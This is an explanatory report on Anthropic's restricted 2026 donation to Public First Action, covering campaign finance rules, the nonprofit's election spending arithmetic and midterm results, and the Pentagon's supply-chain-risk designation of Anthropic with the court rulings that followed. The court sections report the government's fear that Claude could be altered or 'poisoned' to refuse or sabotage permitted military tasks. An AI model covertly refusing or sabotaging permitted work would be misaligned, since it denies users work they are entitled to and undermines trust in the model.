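In late 2025, the Washington Examiner warned that Anthropic could get around all these rules by sending money to the super PACs through Public First Action. Craig Holman, who lobbies on campaign finance for Public Citizen, told the newspaper that earmarking a gift to the nonprofit for a super PAC would still be illegal, but that the FEC tends to "look the other way" when contractors give indirectly. Holman had filed many complaints about such gifts, and none had led to enforcement.

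The Examiner cited Public Citizen's research on Koch Industries in the 2012 election as a precedent. A Koch subsidiary had more than $50 million in federal contracts while, according to the newspaper, the company channelled $274 million through nonprofits. Two of the groups eventually paid a total of $190,000 in fines for failing to report their spending properly. The authorities did little about indirect spending in this prominent case, but that does not establish that the contractor ban permits it, because the fines concerned a different rule.

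The ban is broad. It covers indirect contributions and gifts to "any person" for a political purpose, and a nonprofit is legally a person. But a prosecutor would have to prove the purpose, which can be difficult. The purpose is clear if a company tells a nonprofit to send its money to a super PAC, but a company that gives to the nonprofit's general budget can say that it was supporting policy work and that the nonprofit made its own decisions about elections. Outsiders also rarely learn about these gifts, since the donors can stay anonymous.

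Without a restriction, Anthropic would have been in a worse position than most such donors. It had announced the gift itself. Public First Action's founders had said publicly that they meant to elect candidates, and the nonprofit sent $5.5 million to its super PACs within two weeks of the announcement. Someone filing a complaint could have cited these facts to allege that Anthropic knew where its money would go. Anthropic could have replied that knowing what a group does is different from paying it to do so. It isn't clear who would have won, but Anthropic had good reason to avoid the dispute because it had an agreement with the Pentagon.

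Garrahan and Railey advise contractors that give to 501(c)(4) organisations to "take steps" to ensure that their donations do not indirectly violate the ban. They do not specify the steps, but a written condition on the gift is an obvious one. Although they published this advice in May 2026, after Anthropic's disclosure, they present it as ordinary compliance work. The restriction therefore looks more like something any competent lawyer would have proposed than an improvised response to a crisis.

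Public First Action had its own reason to agree. Nobody may knowingly solicit a political contribution from a federal contractor, so its leaders could have broken the law by asking Anthropic for campaign money. They could lawfully ask for money for public education.

A restriction on a donation protects the donor only if the recipient follows it. In 2025, the software company r4 Technologies, a federal contractor, gave money to the Democratic Lieutenant Governors Association for state and local work, which the ban allows. According to a company spokesperson quoted by the Washington Examiner, the association mistakenly put the money into an account that it could use for federal elections. It later moved the money to one that does not pay for elections. If Public First Action made the same mistake with Anthropic's donation, the FEC would have to decide whether to blame Anthropic, which had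 forbidden that use, or Public First Action, which had broken the agreement.

If Public First Action has kept to the condition, and if the condition uses "influence" in the same sense as the law, the gift was legal whether or not Anthropic was a contractor. Anyone calling it an illegal contribution would then have to argue that it indirectly benefited the group's campaign work, for example by freeing other donors' money for the super PACs. The FEC does not appear to have adopted such a theory.

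### Complaints, and a commission that could not act

No complaint about Anthropic's gift has become public. Someone may have filed one, since the FEC keeps complaints confidential while a case is open, but watchdogs usually announce theirs. Campaign Legal Center announced one in May 2026 accusing two super PACs in Leading the Future's network of hiding which companies they were paying for advertisements, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports. The group had also brought the Suffolk case, so it knew the contractor ban well.

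The absence of a complaint is weak evidence that the gift was legal. A watchdog could have made a plausible case between February and April, when the press was describing the gift as campaign money, but it had little to gain from filing a complaint because the FEC could not have acted on it.

The commission has six seats and needs at least four members to approve enforcement. It lost that quorum in the spring of 2025, after two Republican members resigned and President Trump fired Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat. Another resignation later that year left two members. By December 2026, more than 300 enforcement matters were waiting, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). The Senate was due to vote on December 7 on two Republican nominees who would bring the commission back to four. Even then, all four members, two from each party, would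 have to approve any enforcement action.

A company unsure about the law can normally ask the FEC for an advisory opinion, but without a quorum the commission could not issue one in February 2026. Anthropic therefore could not have obtained an official answer in advance on whether its Pentagon agreement was a contract, or on whether an unrestricted gift to Public First Action would count as an indirect contribution. Restricting the gift made both questions much less important.

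Relying on the FEC to remain unable to act would have been unwise. The government has five years to seek civil penalties, so a restored commission could pursue a February 2026 gift until early 2031. The Justice Department can also prosecute knowing and wilful violations of campaign finance law without waiting for the FEC. There is no public sign that it has investigated Anthropic's gift, but when Transformer asked its question in April, the department's lawyers were already opposing Anthropic in two federal courts.

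## Does the restriction keep Anthropic's money out of elections in practice?

If Public First Action honours the restriction, none of Anthropic's $40 million can reach a super PAC or pay for an ad that asks for votes. But the group has other donors, and the tax rule for nonprofits lets it spend more of their money on elections when it also spends Anthropic's money on policy. Publicly available figures suggest that the restriction did little or nothing to lower the amount Public First Action could put into the 2026 midterms.

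### What restricted money can buy

Much of what an advocacy group does doesn't involve candidates. Public First Action can use Anthropic's money to lobby Congress and state legislatures, draft model bills, commission polls and advertise about AI policy. It can also pay for the staff and rent this work requires.

Some of that work can help a campaign without breaking the condition. If the nonprofit publishes a poll showing that voters in a district want AI safeguards, anyone can use the result, including its own super PACs. If it gave those super PACs an unpublished poll, it would be giving them something of value, which the restriction ought to prevent.

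Policy advocacy can also change which issues matter in an election. In its July announcement, Anthropic called the donation one way of trying to "raise the salience" of the debate over AI policy, and asked "policymakers and candidates" to propose measures against the risks. If voters care more about AI, candidates who favour regulating it are likely to benefit, even if no ad mentions them.

AI became an important issue for voters. In an exit poll cited in *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Public First Action probably deserves little of the credit, because local anger about data centres was so strong. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

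### The Gottheimer advertisement

Issue ads about sitting politicians come closest to campaigning. In early 2026, Public First Action ran an ad in New Jersey about Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who co-chairs a House commission on AI and whose seat was up for election that November. According to Transformer, the ad said that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and told voters to call and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards".

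Tax law treats an ad as political activity if it intervenes in a campaign for or against a candidate. The IRS judges this from the circumstances, not just from whether the ad uses particular words. Under its 2004 guidance, an ad is more likely to count if it names a candidate, runs close to an election and targets that candidate's voters. It is less likely to count if it names the candidate only as an official who can act on an issue, or if it is timed to a vote in the legislature.

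The Gottheimer ad resembles both issue advocacy and campaigning. Public First Action ran it well before New Jersey's June 2 primary, asked viewers to make a phone call, and chose a congressman with real influence over AI bills. But the line about needing leaders like him praises him rather than a bill, and could appear unchanged in a re-election ad. The IRS would probably accept the ad as issue advocacy. Transformer writes, a little more cautiously, that such an ad does "not necessarily" count as political activity because it doesn't directly tell viewers how to vote.

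Another of the group's New Jersey ads was safer because it concerned a specific bill and presented the congressman as someone with a vote on it. The ad asked residents to tell him to vote against the bill, which would stop states from creating protections against AI scams.

Under election law, the Gottheimer ad is an issue ad, not express advocacy. An ad is express advocacy if it uses words such as "vote for", "elect" or "defeat", or, under a broader FEC rule, if a reasonable person could understand it only as a call to elect or defeat a named candidate. The Gottheimer ad has another plausible meaning because it asks people to phone him about AI. It also ran before the 30-day reporting period ahead of the primary. Public First Action therefore probably had nothing to report to the FEC.

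Whether the restriction allowed Anthropic's money to pay for this ad depends on what "influence" means in the unpublished grant agreement. The ad was probably allowed if the parties borrowed the term from election law, but it is much harder to defend under the everyday meaning, because it tells a congressman's constituents that the state needs leaders like him. Public First Action doesn't discuss its donors, so outsiders cannot tell whose money it used.

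Transformer concluded that the ban on funding ads for or against candidates "severely restricts" the use of Anthropic's money. That is true in the last weeks of a close race, when a group wants to name the opponent and ask for votes. Earlier in the year, a group can reward a friendly politician with an issue ad that provides much of the benefit of a campaign ad.

### How policy money makes room for election money

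Restricted money can also affect elections indirectly, through the rule that election work must not be a 501(c)(4)'s primary activity. Money that the nonprofit passes to its super PACs counts as election work. By custom, such work must stay below half of the group's spending, but Congress never set that figure. The tax code says a social welfare organisation must operate "exclusively" for social welfare. A Treasury regulation interprets this as "primarily", which lawyers commonly take to mean more than half.

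Suppose a group has $20 million in unrestricted donations. On the customary reading, it can spend just under $10 million on elections and must spend the rest on other work. A company then gives it another $20 million that the group may not use for elections. The group now has $40 million to spend, so its limit rises to just under $20 million. It can spend the company's money on policy and almost all of the original $20 million on elections. The company's donation therefore lets the group spend $10 million more on elections, or up to 50 cents for each restricted dollar.

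| Unrestricted money | Restricted money | Half of the total | Most the group can spend on elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | none | $10 million | just under $10 million |
| $20 million | $20 million | $20 million | just under $20 million |
| $20 million | $40 million | $30 million | $20 million |
| $40 million | none | $20 million | just under $20 million |

The group can spend on elections either all its unrestricted money or just under half its total, whichever is smaller. In this example, a second restricted gift of $20 million adds almost nothing to what it can spend on elections, because the group has run out of money it may use for them.

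In this example, the condition doesn't change how much the group can spend on elections. If the company gave its $20 million without any condition, the group would have $40 million of unrestricted money but could still spend just under $20 million on elections. The condition lowers the limit only when restricted money makes up more than half of the total.

Anthropic's share of Public First Action's money appears to have been well below half. The group said on June 30 that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios. The other $60 million alone would have allowed the group to spend almost $30 million on elections. Anthropic's gift raised that limit to almost $40 million, just as it would have without the condition. Anthropic's second gift, in July, raised the limit to almost $50 million, even if nobody else gave after June.

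These limits are the highest possible, because they assume that other donors attached no conditions and that the group spends everything it raises. The test counts only spending, so unspent money does not raise the limits.

The restriction made a large difference compared with giving to a super PAC, which can spend every dollar on campaign ads. But the ban on contributions by federal contractors probably prevented Anthropic from giving to a super PAC anyway.

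### Is the money interchangeable?

This kind of argument is usually called fungibility: dollars are interchangeable, so money for one purpose frees money for another. In its September report, Campaign Legal Center counted Anthropic among donors who were trying to elect candidates, which it could justify only with some version of this argument.

The argument has limits. Anthropic's $40 million can create room for election spending, but none of it can go to the super PACs, so other donors must still supply every dollar that goes to a campaign.

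Donors who don't mind publicity don't need the nonprofit, because they can give any amount directly to the super PACs, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its employees did. Giving through the nonprofit appeals mainly to people who want to stay anonymous. So to the extent that Anthropic's gift let the network spend more on elections, it made room for money that voters cannot trace.

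The restriction's effect also depends on what Public First Action would have done without Anthropic's gift. If it would have spent heavily on policy work anyway, the gift replaced other donors' money, which the group could then send to its super PACs. If it would have run a much smaller education programme, the gift mostly paid for more education and freed very little money for the super PACs. Determining which is true would require the group's budget, which it doesn't publish. Its 2026 tax return should at least give a total for campaign spending, but it isn't due until 2027.

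### The nonprofit's payments to the super PACs

The payments to the super PACs suggest that Public First Action did not need the extra room for election spending that Anthropic's money created, at least if the true limit is close to half.

The quarterly filings in April put the nonprofit's known contributions at about $5.5 million. Citation Needed's database lists what appears to be a further $3 million transfer on April 16, which would bring the total to about $8.6 million.

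That is about two thirds of the $12.9 million in the database, which includes donations up to late June. Amodei and other Anthropic staff personally gave almost $3.2 million of the rest, and everyone else together gave about $1.2 million.

The same page shows that the three committees had spent $23.3 million, or $10.4 million more than they had raised. This is probably because super PACs must report a campaign ad within a day or two but name their donors only in periodic filings. They may also report an ad before paying for it. So the committees probably either raised most of the $10.4 million after the period covered by the filings in the database or still owed it.

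Filings for one of the committees support this. The database lists $5.1 million raised by Defending Our Values, the Republican super PAC, but the super PAC had raised $8.4 million by the end of September, nearly all of it from the nonprofit.

If the nonprofit provided all of the missing money, it transferred about $19 million for that $23.3 million of advertising. To keep those transfers below half of its spending, it would have had to spend more than $19 million on other work. Anthropic's first gift alone could have covered this. But the $60 million from other donors could have paid for both the transfers and the policy work, with more than $20 million left over.

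A stricter limit would change the answer. If the IRS allowed only a quarter of spending to go to elections, the other donors' $60 million would have supported only $15 million in election spending. Anthropic's $20 million would have raised that to $20 million, enough to cover the $19 million in transfers. Without Anthropic's policy money, the network could not have spent as much as it did on elections.

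### Alex Bores and the other races

The network spent more than half of the $23.3 million supporting one candidate, Alex Bores. It started with $450,000 in February and had spent $13.2 million by the Democratic primary in June, according to Citation Needed. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him.

Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts the network's spending on Bores higher, at about $15 million, which may include spending by allied groups. The lower figure fits the official records better. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from FEC records that the two networks spent $21.3 million on the race, the sum of $13.2 million and $8.1 million.

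Bores finished second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future had helped defeat the candidate it most opposed, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat did not go to an ally of the industry.

The network spent much less on its other major races, including $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee, a Democrat in North Carolina, and $1.5 million for Carlos De La Cruz, a Republican in Texas. It spent nearly $1 million each on Republicans Celeste Maloy in Utah and Rhett Marques in Alabama. In Florida's 25th district, it spent about $860,000 supporting the Republican Scott Singer and $740,000 attacking his rival Daniel Franzese.

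In November the results divided by party. Gage lists four House Democrats backed by the network who won: Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in California. De La Cruz, Marques and Singer lost, as did Alex Mealer, another Texas Republican. The only Republican backed by the network who won was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, for whom it had advertised on the day of Anthropic's first announcement.

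These results are poor evidence of what the money achieved. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in November, so many of the network's Democrats might have won without its help, and its Republicans faced a bad year regardless. Still, about three quarters of the $23.3 million was spent on the races of Bores, De La Cruz, Marques and Singer, none of whom will sit in the new Congress.

Florida's 25th district is also one of the few places where the two networks ended up on opposite sides. Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat Singer, the candidate backed by the network that wanted stricter AI rules. Leading the Future's main target in New York also lost.

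### Totals after the election

Published totals for AI money in the midterms range from $12.9 million to more than $80 million, largely because they measure different things.

| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than $80 million | Money Public First Action says it raised by June 30, including Anthropic's first gift | Axios |
| $12.9 million | Money the network's three super PACs reported raising, with donations up to late June | Citation Needed |
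| $23.3 million | The three super PACs' spending for and against candidates in 14 races | Citation Needed |
| $50.7 million | Spending by both rival networks in the primaries | Sledge |
| $44.4 million | Spending by all super PACs that favour regulation, to November 6 | Gage |
| $72.3 million | Spending by AI-focused super PACs on both sides, to November 6 | Gage |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on both sides in 68 House and Senate races | Stan |

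The $80 million figure comes from the group itself, and FEC filings can confirm only the part that reached the super PACs. The figure may still be right, since a nonprofit need not report its policy budget to the FEC. But not all of that money was available for elections, because Anthropic's restriction alone put a quarter of it off limits for that use.

The $44.4 million is also too high for this network because it includes other groups, such as Guardrails Alliance, which draws on tech workers and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together, which Democratic strategists lead. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported a larger sum, $48 million, in mid-October, three weeks before Gage's figure. Curi's total includes donations by individuals, which may explain why it is higher despite the earlier date.

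The Public First network alone had spent roughly $28 million by late October: $23.3 million in the primaries, about $1.1 million in general election races, and some $3.5 million for Wiener, which is too large to be part of the $1.1 million. If the super PACs' direct donors gave nothing more after June, the nonprofit would have supplied about $24 million of this. That is still below the $30 million limit it would have had on the customary reading without any money from Anthropic. The committees' post-election reports, due at the FEC on December 3, should give a firm number.

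Estimates of Leading the Future's spending are harder to reconcile. Subtracting the Public First network's $23.3 million from Sledge's total leaves about $27.4 million for Leading the Future in the primaries. Stan cites a WIRED report that the group spent about $10 million more in the general election, which brings its total to roughly $37 million. But Gage gives only $27.9 million for the industry's whole side, using Transformer's tracker, which may be missing much of the general election spending. For the South Carolina Senate race, Gage found $3.2 million in FEC records, while press reports put the figure at $4.8 million. Adding $37 million to the $44.4 million on the other side gives about $82 million, much closer to Stan's $79 million than to Gage's $72.3 million.

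### Was the network a "paper tiger"?

Transformer's suggestion in April that Public First Action might be a "paper tiger" was reasonable given the evidence at the time. Bloomberg Government reported that week that Leading the Future had more than $51 million on hand. The Public First super PACs had spent $3.48 million, and nobody knew who would fund more spending if Anthropic could not.

Other people did fund the network's campaigns. In the primaries, the Public First network spent about 85 cents for every dollar spent by Leading the Future, and in the Bores race it outspent Leading the Future by about $5 million. If "paper tiger" means a group that cannot pay for a serious campaign, the description was wrong by June.

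The gap in resources was also smaller than Leading the Future's fundraising claims suggested. In April, the group said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios. An undated page in Citation Needed's database lists only $75.8 million raised by the group's three super PACs. The larger figure may include an affiliated nonprofit and unpaid pledges. Curi reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

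Leading the Future also didn't spend everything it had. It held $31.5 million at the end of June after moving $20 million to its affiliates, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and it finished the election with just over $20 million. Most of its general election money went to safe seats. It lost the competitive races for the Senate in South Carolina and for House seats in Montana and North Carolina. Carson had argued all along that his side could manage with less money because the public agreed with it, and AI's unpopularity in November makes that argument look stronger than it did in April.

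However, both networks held back in the autumn. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The Public First network had spent nearly half of its money on a single primary candidate, who lost, and its roughly $1.1 million of general election spending outside the Wiener race was too little to worry many incumbents. The network showed that it could match Leading the Future in a primary it cared about, but not that it could do so across the country.

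Transformer had also suggested that the belief in Anthropic's backing might attract other donors. If it did, Anthropic's money indirectly helped to pay for elections, which no grant agreement could prevent. Public First Action's organisers, however, attributed the surge of donations in June to a backlash against the industry's attacks on candidates who favour regulation. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and gave to candidates in both parties, told Curi that he got involved after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising and didn't want politicians to be afraid to speak about AI. But Eliosoff is one donor who agreed to be interviewed, and most of the money that reached the super PACs through Public First Action came from people who have never had to give their names or their reasons.

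## What was the Pentagon dispute, and how did the courts decide it?

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February and March 2026, the administration took four measures against the company. A federal judge in California blocked three of them within a month and later ruled them illegal. An appeals court in Washington upheld the fourth, which bars Anthropic from Pentagon work. Only the fourth was in force when Anthropic told Transformer about the restriction on its donation.

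### The contract terms

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using a special version called Claude Gov. By January 2026 the rules for Pentagon users were looser than the commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but they had never allowed lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin recounts this history in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided the case in the Northern District of California. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, did not at first see the two limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while both limits applied.

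The limits existed only as written terms. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have gone against a general policy.

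Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued Anthropic's case in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also thought surveillance law was inadequate. AI makes it possible to monitor Americans in ways Congress had not considered when it wrote the statutes, so a promise to stay within the law would not rule out much.

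The Pentagon answered that the military, under an elected president, decides which lawful operations to carry out, and that a supplier should have no veto. Michael also said Anthropic's leaders told him on December 4 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, a commander might have had to wait for the company's permission during an operation, and it was reasonable to object. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any power over operations beyond its usage policy. Amodei had offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

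When Anthropic announced its donation to Public First Action on February 12, the dispute was already months old, and newspapers had been covering it since January. But according to the court record, the Pentagon first threatened to label the company a supply chain risk on February 24, twelve days after the announcement.

### The orders of February 27

Hegseth made that threat in a meeting with Amodei, where he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security. On February 26, Amodei replied publicly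 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

President Trump posted on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. that Friday, before the deadline, that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition.

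A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Taken literally, this would have stopped a cloud provider with military customers from renting computers to Anthropic, even for work unrelated to the government.

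Civilian agencies began to comply the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". The following week the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used the company's models.

### What the two designations allowed

Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3 under two laws. Both laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier without the usual process for barring a contractor.

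Congress passed what is now Section 3252 in 2010 because it feared that attackers could tamper with military technology as the industry spread around the world. The law lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or weapons, because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. He must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure would work, and explain this to Congress. Lin notes that Section 3252 doesn't let the secretary control other agencies' purchases or make all military contractors cut ties with a company.

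Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It defines a supply chain risk more broadly, as the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. An agency must normally notify the supplier and let it respond before acting, but it can shorten the procedure for urgent national security reasons, as the Pentagon did. The Pentagon used this law to bar Anthropic from supplying it directly or as a subcontractor.

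Anthropic filed two lawsuits because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. A supplier excluded under the 2018 act must challenge the exclusion in the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Anthropic filed there on March 9 and sued the same day in San Francisco over the Section 3252 designation, the presidential directive and Hegseth's order to contractors.

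### The first rulings, and what was in force in mid-April

Anthropic won the first ruling in California. On March 26, Lin issued a preliminary injunction against all three measures before her. Such an order temporarily protects a party that is likely to win its case. She wrote that nothing in the statute supported the "Orwellian notion" behind the designation of an American company (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting*, 2026). The injunction restored the situation that existed before the president's post. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and officials could still lawfully switch to other suppliers. The government appealed on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay.

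The D.C. Circuit, however, refused on April 8 to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The three judges wrote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic had raised "novel and difficult questions", but they did not try to answer them yet. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the harm of making the military keep dealing with a supplier it did not want during a war.

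The judges cited Amodei's own words as evidence that the harm was limited, which weakened Anthropic's claim to need urgent help. On March 5 he had publicly assured customers that the "vast majority" of them would be unaffected, because the designation covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. The judges also cited a message reassuring employees that the public saw Anthropic as heroes and that its app had risen to second place in the app store.

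Transformer published Anthropic's disclosure between April 13 and 15, five to seven days after this defeat. Throughout that period, the legal position was as follows.

| Measure | What it barred | Status in mid-April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential directive | All federal agencies from using Anthropic's technology | Blocked since March 26 |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Companies that do business with the military from any dealings with Anthropic | Blocked since March 26 |
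| Section 3252 designation | Anthropic from supplying the Pentagon's national security systems | Blocked since March 26 |
| Section 4713 designation | Anthropic from Pentagon contracts and subcontracts | In force |

The Pentagon was already removing Claude from its systems. A March 5 memorandum had given its offices 180 days to finish, and the D.C. Circuit wrote that the Pentagon had also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. Other military contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it in work for other customers. Civilian agencies could buy it again.

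Neither court had made a final decision. Anthropic's main brief in Washington was due on April 22, and the government's appeal in California was undecided, so Anthropic could still lose the protection it had. But its relations with the administration were improving in some ways. On April 7 it had announced that it would share Mythos, a new model with unusual hacking ability, with selected organisations for defensive work, and it had briefed senior officials beforehand. Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17, two to four days after Transformer's report. An Anthropic executive described the talks to the court as "productive and constructive".

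### The reasons the government gave

The Pentagon's case for the Section 3252 designation rests on one four-page memorandum, which Michael signed on March 2, the first business day after Hegseth announced the result. Michael was still negotiating with Anthropic at the time. He wrote that the company had gone from a manageable business problem to an "unacceptable national security threat" during the talks, and gave these reasons:

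- Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law.
- It asked for a role in approving operations.
- It used the talks for publicity and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
- Its leaders questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

The last point refers to a remark an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor. Amodei had told the Pentagon before February 27 that the company did not object to that use of Claude. Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its limits.

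These reasons do not include political donations. Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned Public First Action in his post, and the gift does not come up in Lin's 59-page order or in the D.C. Circuit's April account of the dispute. The Pentagon did collect Amodei's public statements for the record, including a February 12 interview with the New York Times. Anthropic announced its gift that same day, so an official who wanted to add it to the complaints could easily have found it.

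The parts of the record closest to party politics are Trump's "radical left" remark and a message from Amodei to his staff, which leaked in early March. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic for not supporting Trump, for supporting AI regulation and for holding to its limits. The message is evidence of what Amodei believed, and he had an obvious interest in believing it. Lin also pointed out that the message leaked the day after the designation, so the leak cannot have been a reason for it.

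The donation's absence from the record does not rule out a hidden motive, since officials who resented it would have had good reason not to say so in a document that a court might read. It is a little more informative that Anthropic apparently didn't raise the donation either. The company was trying to prove that the government had punished it for protected speech, and a donation to a group that campaigns for AI regulation would have been a useful extra example, but Lin's order gives no sign that Anthropic's lawyers used it. They may have thought the evidence was too thin, or they may not have wanted to draw a judge's attention to a large gift from a federal contractor to a group with super PACs.

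### Lin's judgment of August 27

Lin made her ruling final in August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment, the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, and the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to stay within their powers and give real reasons for what they do.

On its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial motive for the three measures. The government replied that it had acted on a contract dispute and would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not convinced, because the two limits had applied for two years without anybody calling them a security risk, and Michael had complained repeatedly in his memorandum about Anthropic's statements to the press. The government had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter future versions of Claude whatever the contract said. Lin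 took this as a concession that signing on February 27 would not have protected the company.

Lin also relied on an email that Michael sent to Amodei on March 4, the day after the designation, saying of the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here." She concluded that officials were negotiating in private while punishing Anthropic in public for its criticism. The email makes it hard to believe that Michael feared sabotage, but it is also consistent with the Pentagon using the designation as leverage to get the contract it wanted. That would still be a misuse of Section 3252, though the motive would have less to do with speech.

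The due process ruling was simpler. The government had officially labelled an American company an adversary and taken away its right to compete for federal work, without warning it or letting it respond. Lin thought a warning would have mattered because Michael's main fear, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, was mistaken. According to evidence the government did not dispute, Anthropic cannot reach a Claude model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the model does not change on its own. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before they approve it. By the summer the government had dropped the interference claim and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future update.

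Lin found several other faults in the Section 3252 designation:

- Congress had aimed the law at covert sabotage, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly.
- Nothing in the record showed that Hegseth had considered a milder measure, such as simply ending the contract.
- Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who runs research and engineering, had written it.
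- The speed of the process suggested that officials had written the reasons to fit a decision already made.

The government conceded that no statute had allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing business with Anthropic.

Anthropic did not win on every claim. Lin rejected its argument that the president had no constitutional authority to issue such a directive, and she ruled for several agencies on some or all of the claims because they had done little or nothing to carry it out. She also repeated that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes.

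### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of September 25

The Pentagon did not think Lin's judgment should affect the case in Washington. It told the D.C. Circuit that the two designations were "distinct agency actions" with different scopes and procedures, according to MLex (2026). One difference was that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a chance to object to the Section 4713 designation after making it. Anthropic asked the Pentagon to reconsider, received an answer in early June, and filed a second petition, which the court joined to the first.

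Two of the three judges had expressed doubts about Anthropic's case at the May 19 hearing. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable and that Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The same could be said of any advanced AI model. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, focused more on whether Anthropic could be trusted and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, answered that a customer who distrusts a supplier can stop buying from it.

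On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote the opinion, and Rao joined it. The court's central finding, quoted in the Associated Press story *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), was that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that Claude would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by contract. The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's job and that he "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On the First Amendment, it decided that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms and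 not from its speech, according to the headline of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic did fall within the legal definition of a supply chain risk, but that was the majority's view, so the summary probably omits a "not".

The courts could disagree about the designations without either misreading its statute. Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was a potential "adversary" that might subvert a military system, while the D.C. Circuit had to find only that a person might manipulate a product. Lin was also judging a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors, which are much harder to justify as security precautions than a Pentagon decision about its own suppliers.

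The two rulings conflict on the government's motive. Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit's majority found that it was reacting to a refusal in a negotiation. Michael's memorandum supports both explanations, since it complains about the contract terms and about the press. Lin's explanation fits the posts by Trump and Hegseth better, because a customer who only wanted different terms would have had no reason to forbid other companies from trading with the supplier. The Section 4713 designation fits the majority's explanation better, because it covers only the Pentagon's own contracts.

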